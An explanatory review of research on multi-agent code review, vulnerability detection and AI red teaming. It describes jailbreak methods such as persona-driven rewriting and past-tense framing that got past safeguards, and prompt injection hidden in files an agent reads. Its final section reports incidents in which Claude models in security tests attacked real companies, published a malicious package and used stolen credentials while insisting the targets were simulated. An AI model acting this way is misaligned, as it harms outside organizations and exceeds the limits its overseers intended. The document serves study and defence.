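The third problem would favor the mixed pair, and the fourth might too. When Song repeated the comparison with published data from another benchmark, the mixed pair gained 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

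Design reviews usually start from documents, so the results on tutorials could matter for them. Every arrangement with a different model scored between 30% and 42% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 17% to 25% for every arrangement in which Opus reviewed its own text. On code, Opus did best. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the language problem may have affected them, but they give an organizer some reason to have a different model review a design document that a model wrote.

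Mixing models did not improve results in two other experiments. In CRBugBench, three different models did slightly worse than three copies of gpt-5.6-sol, possibly because the orchestrator discarded some findings. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), adding a second model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered F1, because the models mostly found the same bugs and the second added its own false alarms. None of the five models found anything in 19 of the 150 code samples.

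Different models also tend to find and miss the same flaws. *PROBE* includes nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna that can be compared with another model. When all nine found one of the maintainers' bugs, the other model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none did. In SecPRBench, the best four models together found 241 of the 265 flaws, and the other four added one. All eight missed the remaining 23, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their misses were independent.

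Upgrading the model did more than any of these combinations. GPT-6 sol found 76.2% of the flaws in SecPRBench, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, found 55.8% with the same tools and effort setting. The newer model found 58 flaws that the older one had missed, missed four that the older one had found, and cost slightly less per review. An organizer using an older model might gain more from switching to a newer one than from choosing lenses carefully.

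A human reviewer may be a more useful partner for a review agent than another model. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after merging the code, but it missed about 20% of those that people had caught before merging. Although neither had been assigned a specialty, people were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems.

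Song also ran a small test in which three models each audited two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings from the same model under different viewpoints had an average Jaccard similarity of 22.8%, compared with 15.2% for different models under the same viewpoint. These figures suggest that changing the model varied the findings more than changing the viewpoint did. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and one model reported nothing about the smaller library from two of the three viewpoints. No model repeated a viewpoint either, so part of the difference between viewpoints could be ordinary variation between identical runs.

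## Specialist agents and false alarms in vulnerability detection

CRBugBench counts the known bugs that a review finds but not the false alarms it raises. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) counts both for a system that looks for vulnerabilities in Python code using four specialist agents, one each for security, correctness, performance and style.

Each agent works in up to three steps. It compares the code with patterns of known problems, retrieves similar examples from a library, and asks Claude Opus 4.5 for a verdict of pass, warning or fail. The correctness agent skips the model on simple code if it has already found a pattern match, and the style agent never uses the model. The system flags the code if the security or correctness agent gives a warning or a fail.

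The test set had 100 vulnerable samples and 102 fixed ones.

| Configuration | Vulnerable samples flagged | Fixed samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Security agent alone | 65.7% | not reported |
| All except the correctness agent | 71.7% | not reported |
| All four agents | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| All four, without retrieved examples | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| All four, weighted vote | 37.7% | 35.3% |

Rajan credits the other three agents with a gain of 17 percentage points over the security agent alone. But if only security and correctness warnings count, the performance and style agents can't add anything, so the first two rows should match. They differ by six points. Either the experiment used a different rule, or results varied between runs by much more than the 0.6-point standard deviation Rajan reports for the full system.

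### What the extra recall is worth

The full system flagged fixed samples slightly more often than vulnerable ones, with a precision of 48.8% and an F1 of 61.4%. Flagging all 202 samples without reading them would have scored higher on both measures, with a precision of 49.5% and an F1 of 66.2%, and its recall would have been 100%.

Rajan doesn't report how many fixed samples the security agent flagged by itself, so the experiment can't show that the other agents made the system better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. They may only have made it flag more of both.

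Randomly flagging half of the samples that the security agent passed would have raised recall from 65.7% to about 83%, the same recall that adding the other agents produced. The false positive rate would have reached 85% if the security agent alone had flagged 70% of the fixed samples. The other agents therefore did better than random flagging only if the security agent's own false positive rate was above 70%, in which case it was already flagging fixed samples more often than vulnerable ones.

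The weighted vote makes the system flag less. It multiplies each agent's verdict (0 for a pass, 0.5 for a warning, 1 for a fail) by the agent's confidence and its weight, and adds the results. Security has a weight of 0.45, correctness 0.35, performance 0.15 and style 0.05. A fully confident warning from the correctness agent, which would be enough to flag a sample under the default rule, adds only 0.175 to this score. With weighted voting, recall dropped to 37.7% and the false positive rate to 35.3%. With about 100 samples of each kind, that 2.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that the weighted vote made the system better at choosing what to flag.

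The comparison also didn't match effort, because the full system, which costs $0.46 per sample, runs more agents than the security-only version. The security agent queries the model three times and takes the majority verdict, which can discard a vulnerability that only one run detected. Rajan could have tested repeated review at no extra cost by flagging a sample whenever any of those three runs reported a vulnerability.

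Rajan argues that the false alarms are acceptable in a security audit because a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes up only an engineer's time. That would justify a low threshold for flagging code in a system that can tell vulnerable code from safe code. But this system cleared about 33 of the 202 samples, and about 17 of those were vulnerable. An engineer who skipped the cleared samples would have saved little time and missed about as many vulnerabilities as by skipping the same number of samples at random.

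The test may exaggerate the problem because it was unusually hard. A fixed sample can differ from a vulnerable one by a single added check, so the system would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. The labels can also be wrong. *VulValidate* (2026) describes a tool that ran the old and fixed versions of functions from two other datasets and confirmed only 57.2% of the labels. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) traces some false labels to security patches that also made unrelated changes to a function.

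Despite those difficulties, GPT-3.5 with extra training on labeled examples had a recall of 81.3% and a precision of 63.9% on the same benchmark. If half of its test samples were vulnerable and half were fixed, it flagged about 46% of the fixed ones, roughly half as many as MultiVer did at almost the same recall.

### Specialists that find almost nothing

*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) did report false alarms for each specialist in an earlier system, CodeX-Verify. That system has the same four specialties, but its agents apply fixed rules instead of using a language model. Rajan tested all 15 combinations of agents on 29 code samples. The published percentages imply that 24 of the samples had bugs and five didn't.

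| Agents | Bugs found, of 24 | Sound samples flagged, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 19 | 2 |
| Security | 1 | 0 |
| Performance | 0 | 0 |
| Style | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness and performance | 20 | 2 |
| All four | 18 | 2 |

The paper reports that four agents together are 39.7 percentage points more accurate than single agents. The baseline is the average of the four single agents, three of which found almost nothing. The correctness agent alone was 3.5 points more accurate than the full system, a difference of one sample.

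The agents' scores correlated at between 0.05 and 0.25, which Rajan takes as confirmation that they detect different bugs. But the scores of an agent that finds no bugs would also correlate weakly with those of an agent that finds most of them. Rajan also proves that several informative agents provide more information than one if their outputs are independent given whether the code has a bug. A voting rule can still discard that information, and the rule used here missed a bug that the correctness agent had found.

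### Giving the code a defender

An organizer can have other agents challenge each finding before anyone acts on it, instead of changing the voting rule. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes VulTrial, a system modeled on a court. One agent acts as a security researcher and lists possible vulnerabilities. A second plays the code's author and either disputes each finding or proposes a fix. A third summarizes both sides, and a fourth decides which findings are valid. Only the first agent has to search for vulnerabilities, so the other three could evaluate findings from either assigned or open-ended review.

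The researchers tested VulTrial with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 435 pairs of similar functions, one vulnerable and one not. The best-performing version, whose summarizing agent had extra training, flagged 57.5% of the vulnerable functions and 47.1% of the non-vulnerable ones. Without the code author, the agent that defends the code, it flagged 78.2% and 73.6%. Including the code author therefore removed many correct findings but even more false alarms, and widened the gap between the two rates from about 5 percentage points to about 10.

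As the argument continued over three rounds, the share of pairs in which the system classified both functions correctly fell from 22.1% to 18.6%. The code author conceded more with time. It accepted 1.7 findings for each one it disputed in the first round, and three for each one it disputed by the third.

### How many findings someone has to read

Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested VulTrial with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared it with several single-agent methods, including their own, Creed. Creed has the model state what a function does, what the developer must have assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable and when it would fail. One function in the test cancels a payment after checking only that the payment is pending and belongs to the right website. Creed identified the assumption that these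 checks were enough authorization, and reported that any user of the site could cancel someone else's payment.

The test used 50 functions with known vulnerabilities. A method got credit only if it explained the actual flaw, which is stricter than flagging the right function. Liu and Böhme also divided total findings by the number of known vulnerabilities found, to estimate how much someone would have to read per vulnerability.

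| Method | Known vulnerabilities found, of 50 | Findings to read per known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| VulTrial | 21 | 3.3 |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 27 | 5.2 |
| One agent, extended thinking | 34 | 11.3 |
| Creed | 39 | 7.9 |
| Creed, first two findings per function | 34 | 2.9 |
| VulTrial with Creed as its first agent | 18 | 2.8 |

VulTrial required the least reading of the four complete methods, but it found the fewest vulnerabilities. It also used about 17,300 tokens per function, twice as many as Creed and more than six times as many as the agent reasoning step by step.

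The last row is the best test of what the challengers add, because it starts with Creed's search method. By itself, Creed found 39 known vulnerabilities among 310 findings. When the other agents could challenge its findings, about 50 remained, including 18 known vulnerabilities. If Creed reported the same things both times, the challengers rejected more than half of the known vulnerabilities it had found.

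Reading only Creed's first two findings for each function would have worked much better than the debate between agents. It finds 34 of the 50 vulnerabilities with almost the same amount of reading per vulnerability, even though Creed doesn't deliberately rank its findings. A debate should at least do better than stopping after two findings.

These reading burdens are upper limits, because a finding that doesn't match the known vulnerability may still be real. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding that Creed reported for each function. Of the 50 findings, 23 matched the known vulnerability, 14 described other real ones and 13 were false. In ten of the false findings, Creed had correctly identified what could go wrong, but other code prevented it. A challenger that sees only the same function can't settle such a finding. For boundary failures in particular, the challenger may need to see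 more of the system than the specialist that reported the finding.

### A critic that gives in

Challengers can also fail by agreeing. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a setup in which one agent writes code, a second reviews it, and a third criticizes the review. The critic must identify false findings and any bugs the reviewer missed. The first agent changes the code only after the reviewer and critic agree or complete five rounds.

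The arrangement with a critic produced correct programs for 87% of 105 programming problems. A five-agent system called MARS solved 82% according to the paper's table, although the text gives 85%. MARS has an author, three reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews. The reviewers have identical instructions, so the result is a comparison of a critic with repeated review, not with specialists.

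The comparison also doesn't control for effort. Three agents can use as much computing as five if they exchange more messages. Qiu and Gill note that no method they tested was both cheaper and better than theirs, but that is true of any method that scores highest, whatever it costs.

The same arrangement initially came last at reviewing 100 real pull requests. Another model compared the findings with human reviewers' comments and scored them on F1.

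| Arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, original instructions | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic, revised instructions | 0.533 |

Qiu and Gill describe two ways the agents agreed too readily. In one review, the critic accepted all of the reviewer's doubtful findings and added another. In a second review, the critic raised a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left the bug out. A reader would have seen two agents agreeing and might reasonably have trusted that review more.

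Under the revised instructions, a critic who disagrees with a finding must either cite code that contradicts it or say that the objection is only a concern. In the second case, the reviewer must cite code that confirms the bug or drop the finding. This change raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533 without adding an agent.

That improvement may not carry over fully to other code. Qiu and Gill based the new instructions on failures in this benchmark and then tested them on the same 100 pull requests. They didn't revise the other methods' instructions in the same way. The lead over two independent reviewers is only 0.03, which could easily disappear on new pull requests. Reporting a real bug also lowers F1 if no human reviewer mentioned it.

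In a third test, the agents had to fix 500 reported software problems. The original reviewer and critic fixed 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for a single agent, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. A doubtful finding can do more harm than wasting a reader's time. In one case, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone called a certain function separately, the critic didn't object that this was beyond the task, and the first agent made an unnecessary change. The fix failed its tests, while the single agent's simpler one passed.

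### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic sells a code review system that combines specialist agents with a check on their findings. According to its documentation, *Code Review*, several agents read a pull request and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of issue. Another step checks their findings against how the code behaves to filter out false positives. The system then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity.

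This makes it an assigned review, though Anthropic doesn't say which classes the agents get. According to the documentation, the system as a whole looks for logic errors, security vulnerabilities, broken edge cases and regressions (changes that break something that used to work).

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the launch announcement, gives results from the company's own use:

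- The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.
- The system reported findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues.
- It reported findings on 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5 issues.
- Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

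The last figure in the list is encouraging, but it isn't a measured false positive rate. In the product, developers can rate a finding as useful, or as wrong or noisy. If Anthropic's engineers used a similar rating system, false findings they left unrated would have made the system look more precise than it was. The increase from 16% to 54% counts comments, not confirmed bugs. Its baseline is also weak, because Anthropic introduced the system when its developers were writing much more code and many pull requests got only a quick look.

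Developers can also run a quick review on their own computers, or a deeper one called ultrareview on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* states that ultrareview independently reproduces every finding it reports, and that its larger team of agents finds issues the local review can miss. It gives no figures for either claim. Because an agent can't make a program fail by sounding confident, reproducing a bug should be a stronger check than arguing about it, though it can't recover bugs that no agent reported.

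Neither the announcement nor the documentation compares the specialists with a single reviewer, or with several identical reviewers followed by the same verification step. The second comparison would show whether dividing the work among specialists helps, and the cost shouldn't rule it out. In CRBugBench, pooling three identical reviewers cost $5 to $7.50 per change, well below what Anthropic charges for a typical review.

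## Red teaming AI models with assigned personas, instructions and harm areas

AI red teamers mostly send prompts to a running model to see whether it responds with something harmful, whereas code reviewers read what somebody has written. Nobody has a full list of the prompts that would get a harmful response, so researchers rarely measure recall. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a response a person or another model classifies as harmful.

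A red team can have a high success rate and still find few failures. Suppose red teamers send the invented shop's refund agent 50 messages claiming that a parcel never arrived, and the agent pays every time without checking. Those are 50 successful attacks but only one failure, because a single fix would stop them all. Rewording the messages would make the prompts more varied without revealing another failure. A message that gets the agent to disclose another customer's address would reveal a second one. An organizer choosing lenses needs to know about distinct failures, but most researchers count successes or measure how varied the prompts are.

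### How red teams divide the work

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from, in effect, "make the AI behave badly" to naming one area of harm and splitting it into subcategories. Some included worked examples or defined what counts as harmful, and others left both to the red teamer.

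In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe operations in which Microsoft's AI red team acted as a scammer, a person in distress and an average user. They think a harmful response is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. In one operation, testers asked an image generator for everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They generated 50 images per prompt and counted how often the model drew each role as a man or a woman. A tester trying only to defeat the model's safeguards would have had no reason to make such an innocent request.

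### The case for leaving the search open

The best argument for open-ended red teaming is that new abilities can create harms that nobody has thought to list. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft make this argument against safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, writing that "these datasets measure preexisting notions of harm". When models became more persuasive, the team wondered whether criminals could use one to automate scams, so they connected a model to speech software and built a working demonstration. A list of lenses written a few years earlier would probably have left out this harm.

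Some of the team's other findings depended on combining parts of a system. In one operation, the testers used one weakness to learn an application's internal functions and another to get a script that called them. They then ran the script to extract private user data. A tester confined to one of these steps might have seen only a minor problem. In another case, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component that had nothing to do with the AI model.

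This evidence comes from experience with more than 80 operations, not from a test of open-ended review. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many of their findings testers with assigned lenses would have missed. A benchmark is also much more rigid than a lens, since a person told to look for privacy failures can still invent new ways to cause them. The Microsoft team also gives reviews some structure by recommending that testers start from possible real-world harms and work backward to how someone might cause them, much as STPA analysts start from losses.

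### STAR's instructions for human red teamers

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, argue that open-ended red teaming can be narrow in practice, because people gravitate toward familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. At Google DeepMind, they had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in up to five parameters:

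- the rule that the red teamer should get the model to break
- how aggressively to try
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information
- a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

The red teamers spent 1,614 hours on their conversations, or just under 12 minutes on each. Judging the conversations took another 1,622 hours. Weidinger and colleagues say the method allows more targeted exploration at no increased cost, but they had no open-ended group to compare hours with.

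Instead, the researchers compared the conversations with two older collections from red teamers who had more open-ended instructions. One came from Anthropic's red teaming in 2022 and the other from a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. A program placed similar conversations near each other on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters, which the researchers labeled by topic. They judged coverage mainly by looking at how widely each collection spread over the map.

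The paper's abstract describes STAR as having "improved coverage", but the map's caption describes its coverage as similar to that of the other approaches. The published counts suggest that it was similar at best, since the three most common topics account for 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR did concentrate on the areas its organizers had chosen, especially race and gender. This helps an organizer who knows which areas matter, but it doesn't show that parameters lead people to explore more areas.

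The comparison also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of these, but only 1.3% of the STAR conversations and even less of the other two collections. So both the assigned and the more open-ended red teamers seem to have mostly overlooked an area where users often reported problems. Some of those users may have flagged advice that was merely unhelpful, and the conversations differ in style, which affects the map.

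Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison. The collections involved different models, people and tasks. The topics can't be counted as failures, because the map includes conversations in which the model did nothing wrong.

STAR's random assignment of parameters provides better evidence. The model's failures for combinations of race and gender were not just the sum of its failures for each (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of color than about white men. This resembles a boundary failure, and one reviewer assigned to race and another assigned to gender could both have missed it. Combining parameters at random is an easy way to make people look at such combinations, though someone still has to put both parameters on the list.

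Red teamers also seem to have found failures outside their assigned rule. If the paper's table is captioned correctly, red teamers who attacked a demographic group they belonged to got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and at least one rule in 41%. For those who attacked other groups, the figures were 29% and 35%. Neither difference between the two sets of red teamers was significant.

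Judges from the targeted group decided that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. An experimenter who gives each lens its own expert judges could therefore mistake a difference in judging for a difference in what the lenses found.

### Broad and narrow instructions

Feffer and colleagues ran the kind of controlled experiment that STAR lacked, but used language models instead of human red teamers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a model rewrite each one for three areas of harm. Each area had a broad version, a narrower version, and a version that named one specific harm. The same attacking model then wrote 100 prompts for each of the resulting 45 sets and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

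| Area of harm | Broad area | Narrower area | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All attacks | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Only psychological harm follows the pattern in the bottom row, where attacks succeeded more often with broad or very specific instructions than with those in between. That row is therefore not a reliable guide to how specific an organizer's instructions should be for every harm area. For the other two areas, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became narrower. One reason may be that naming a serious harm makes a well-guarded model more likely to refuse. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and 5.3% with the most specific ones.

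The differences are statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than 22,500 attacks would suggest, because each level of detail has only 15 sets of instructions. The most specific level covers just three harms, and choosing three others could change the pattern.

Attackers given broad instructions may also succeed more often because they can choose easier targets. Someone told to look for physical harm in general can avoid the kinds of harm that the model's safeguards block best, which raises the success rate but may leave the most serious failures unfound. Even the broadest instructions named an area of harm, so the experiment has no group that was free to look for any kind of failure.

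Instructions with examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined the harm had a lower rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). These comparisons are weaker because the examples and definitions came with the original instructions, which also differed in other ways.

Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't be used to certify the absence of harms that participants were never told to look for. Feffer and Sinha (2024) had earlier warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater".

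### Giving an automated attacker a persona

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving an automated attacker a persona helps it. It built on RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites harmful requests to get them past a target model's safeguards. RainbowPlus already guides each rewrite with a category of harm and a style of attack, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a second kind of lens to an attacker that already has one.

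The researchers wrote four fixed personas: two expert attackers (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a model created a new persona to suit each request and kept it if it seemed at least as suitable as the current one.

The first experiment attacked only GPT-4o. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, extended it to six models from 2024 and 2025, with these average results:

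| Attacker | Successful attacks | Diversity of prompts | Rounds with any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without a persona | 15.3% | 0.592 | 58.2% |
| Political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 | 67.7% |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 | 78.0% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 | 54.5% |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 | 55.3% |
| New expert for each request | 22.3% | 0.632 | 62.2% |
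| New ordinary user for each request | 16.0% | 0.670 | 60.8% |

Both fixed expert personas raised the success rate but made the prompts less varied. The revisionist persona had the most successes, apparently because setting a request in the past often bypassed the safeguards. If so, many of those successes may have exploited the same weakness. Teams using Persona non Grata, which also has people imagine a particular attacker, had a similarly narrow focus.

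Combining RainbowPlus with an expert invented for each request improved both success and diversity compared with RainbowPlus alone, though the revisionist still succeeded more often. Without RainbowPlus's harm categories and attack styles, the invented experts succeeded 19.0% of the time and their diversity score fell to 0.510. An organizer might also get more from combining a persona with an area of harm than from using either alone.

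The diversity score measures how little the prompts repeat each other's words. Two prompts can exploit one weakness in completely different words, or two weaknesses in nearly the same words. The last column measures breadth differently, as the share of rounds in which at least one of the program's batch of rewrites succeeded. That share was 78.0% for the revisionist and 62.2% for the invented experts. The revisionist's prompts were more repetitive but worked in more rounds, though neither measure counts distinct failures.

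The effort wasn't fully matched, because inventing and rating personas takes extra model calls. GPT-4o also both wrote the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, so any judging mistakes would affect these rates. The GPT-4o results in the two papers are identical, so only the other five models provide new evidence.

Deng and colleagues also let 11 professionals write their own personas. Ten of them based at least one persona on themselves, but people writing in the first person were more reluctant to pursue harmful content. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Assigning people viewpoints close to their own may produce more realistic prompts but fewer serious attacks.

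Participants who put more effort into editing the resulting prompts tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less often (−0.68). With only 11 participants, these correlations are tentative evidence. Everyone had about 30 minutes for this part, so writing another persona left less time to make an attack work.

### Rewarding success alone

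An attacker can also narrow its search without a persona if its training rewards only success. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model this way while training a defending model to resist it. In three runs, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, but its attacks on any one target became 61% to 63% as varied as before training. This measure of variety compares meaning instead of counting repeated words, so it better indicates whether an attacker is trying different ideas.

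None of the runs met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity until the last of three checks, and in two runs the attacks first became more varied than at the start. An organizer who looked only at the early results could have concluded that there was no problem.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that the more successful trained attackers also produced more varied successful attacks. But an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers, which fits Tava's result.

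### One strong tester or a varied group

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) counted types of attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent could use files, email, the web and a command line. The researchers hid malicious instructions in files the agent would read, and automated testers tried requests that might lead the agent to obey them. An attack counted as verified only if the agent read such an instruction and then immediately carried out a dangerous action.

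| Testers, 180 seconds in total | Findings | Verified attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enhanced tester | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Three testers with different strategies | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Three identical simple testers | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| One simple tester | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between quantity and diversity, because the enhanced tester found more attacks and the varied group found more types of attack. But each row reports a single run, and all four runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In another part of the study, changing only the seed changed the number of findings from 0 to 16, so a difference between five attacks and two could easily be luck.

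The third row also counts against the varied group. In the same time, three identical testers found as many types of attack as the varied group and one more attack in total, and a larger share of their findings were real. One tester in the varied group found both of its attacks and the other two found none, so the group's second type of attack didn't come from combining strategies.

In a separate experiment, Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 testers with different seeds for 60 seconds each. The number of attack types stopped growing at four with about 20 testers. The other 80 found only more attacks of those types, bringing the total to 54. At that point, a new lens might be more useful than another repeated run, unless the detector couldn't recognize any other type. The researchers could test this by giving some of those 80 testers a different target and checking whether a fifth type appears.

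## Reviewing an AI deployment: threat frameworks and a failure that crossed them

Someone reviewing a deployed AI agent has to consider the model, its instructions, its tools, the network around it and the people who run it. Several frameworks offer ways to divide that work among reviewers.

### What each framework would assign to a reviewer

The US nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. It groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or stealing credentials. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, and MITRE added more in February 2026. If each reviewer of the invented shop's refund agent took one tactic, the initial-access reviewer would look at the order notes, and the persistence reviewer would look at the agent's memory, where a hidden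 instruction can survive for a week.

A set of lenses copied from ATLAS can go out of date quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for September 2025. The November version has 84, so at least 18 of them (21%) were new. MITRE also began labeling techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. Techniques labeled "feasible" have worked in research, so an organizer short of time might leave them until last.

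OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, publishes lists of ten risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions) and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs). A separate list for agents, released in December 2025, includes memory poisoning, misuse of tools, cascading failures and rogue agents. Each risk could become one reviewer's lens, but ten such lenses would not cover everything. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM in the Middle* that systems built on language models also face the same threats as ordinary software.

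MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Assigning one layer to each reviewer divides the review by component. Analysts using MAESTRO are also supposed to look for threats that cross layers, and an organizer would have to assign that search to somebody.

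*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. The shop's small diagram gave 25 pairs of element and category under STRIDE. If the new category applies only to the agent, ASTRIDE gives 26, and the one added pair has to cover most of what is new about the system.

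None of the experiments in earlier sections assigned reviewers ATLAS tactics, OWASP risks or MAESTRO layers, so they can't show whether reviewers find more with these lenses than in open-ended review. ASTRIDE's developers evaluated their software. They trained three models on about 1,200 automatically generated records of system diagrams, with the threats already labeled, and had another model combine the predictions. This tests whether models can learn the labels, but not whether ASTRIDE's categories help anyone find threats that the labels leave out.

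### How Claude models got into real companies' systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve secret information. All four prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

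Irregular, the company that built the tests, gives its account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had chosen a company name they believed was fictional, but the name matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

A test environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, decided that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into neighboring systems belonging to unrelated organizations. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name. Anthropic replayed the run from that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

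Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise materials that an employee of the target would install a certain Python package that didn't exist yet. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the output of each of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. The original model had clearly labeled only about 1% as real. Part of the gap must come from asking the fresh copies directly, since the original often didn't address the question, but the original also described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation.

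### Which reviewer would have been responsible

The table shows one plausible way to sort the facts if an organizer had given each reviewer a category from one of the frameworks. "None" means no category clearly fits.

| Fact | ATLAS | OWASP | MAESTRO | ASTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test had internet access | None | Excessive agency | Deployment and infrastructure | Elevation of privilege, perhaps |
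| The prompt denied this and set no limits on targets | None | None | Agent frameworks | None |
| The fictional company shared a real one's name | None | None | Data operations, perhaps | None |
| The model explained away signs that targets were real | None | Rogue agents | Foundation models | Agent-specific attacks, perhaps |
| The model stole and used credentials | Credential access | Identity and privilege abuse | Agent ecosystem | Information disclosure |
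| No monitor stopped the runs | None | None | Evaluation and observability | None |
| All of these together | None | Cascading failures, loosely | Cross-layer threats | None |

ATLAS fits badly because it catalogs attacks on AI systems, and in these incidents the AI system was the attacker. OWASP's "cascading failures" mostly concerns faults that spread from one agent to others, whereas each incident involved a single copy of Claude. MAESTRO has a place for every fact and for their combination, but if seven reviewers each took one layer, nobody would review the cross-layer threats. An analyst using STPA could record the combination as a controller acting on an incorrect model of what it controls.

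Anthropic and Irregular had also divided the work between them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says neither knew about the open access and attributes it to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access, but Irregular's environment provided it. A reviewer would have had to compare the prompt with the network to find the contradiction. The prompt alone would have looked like an ordinary statement about a sealed test, and a reviewer who saw only the network might have accepted the connection, because Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access.

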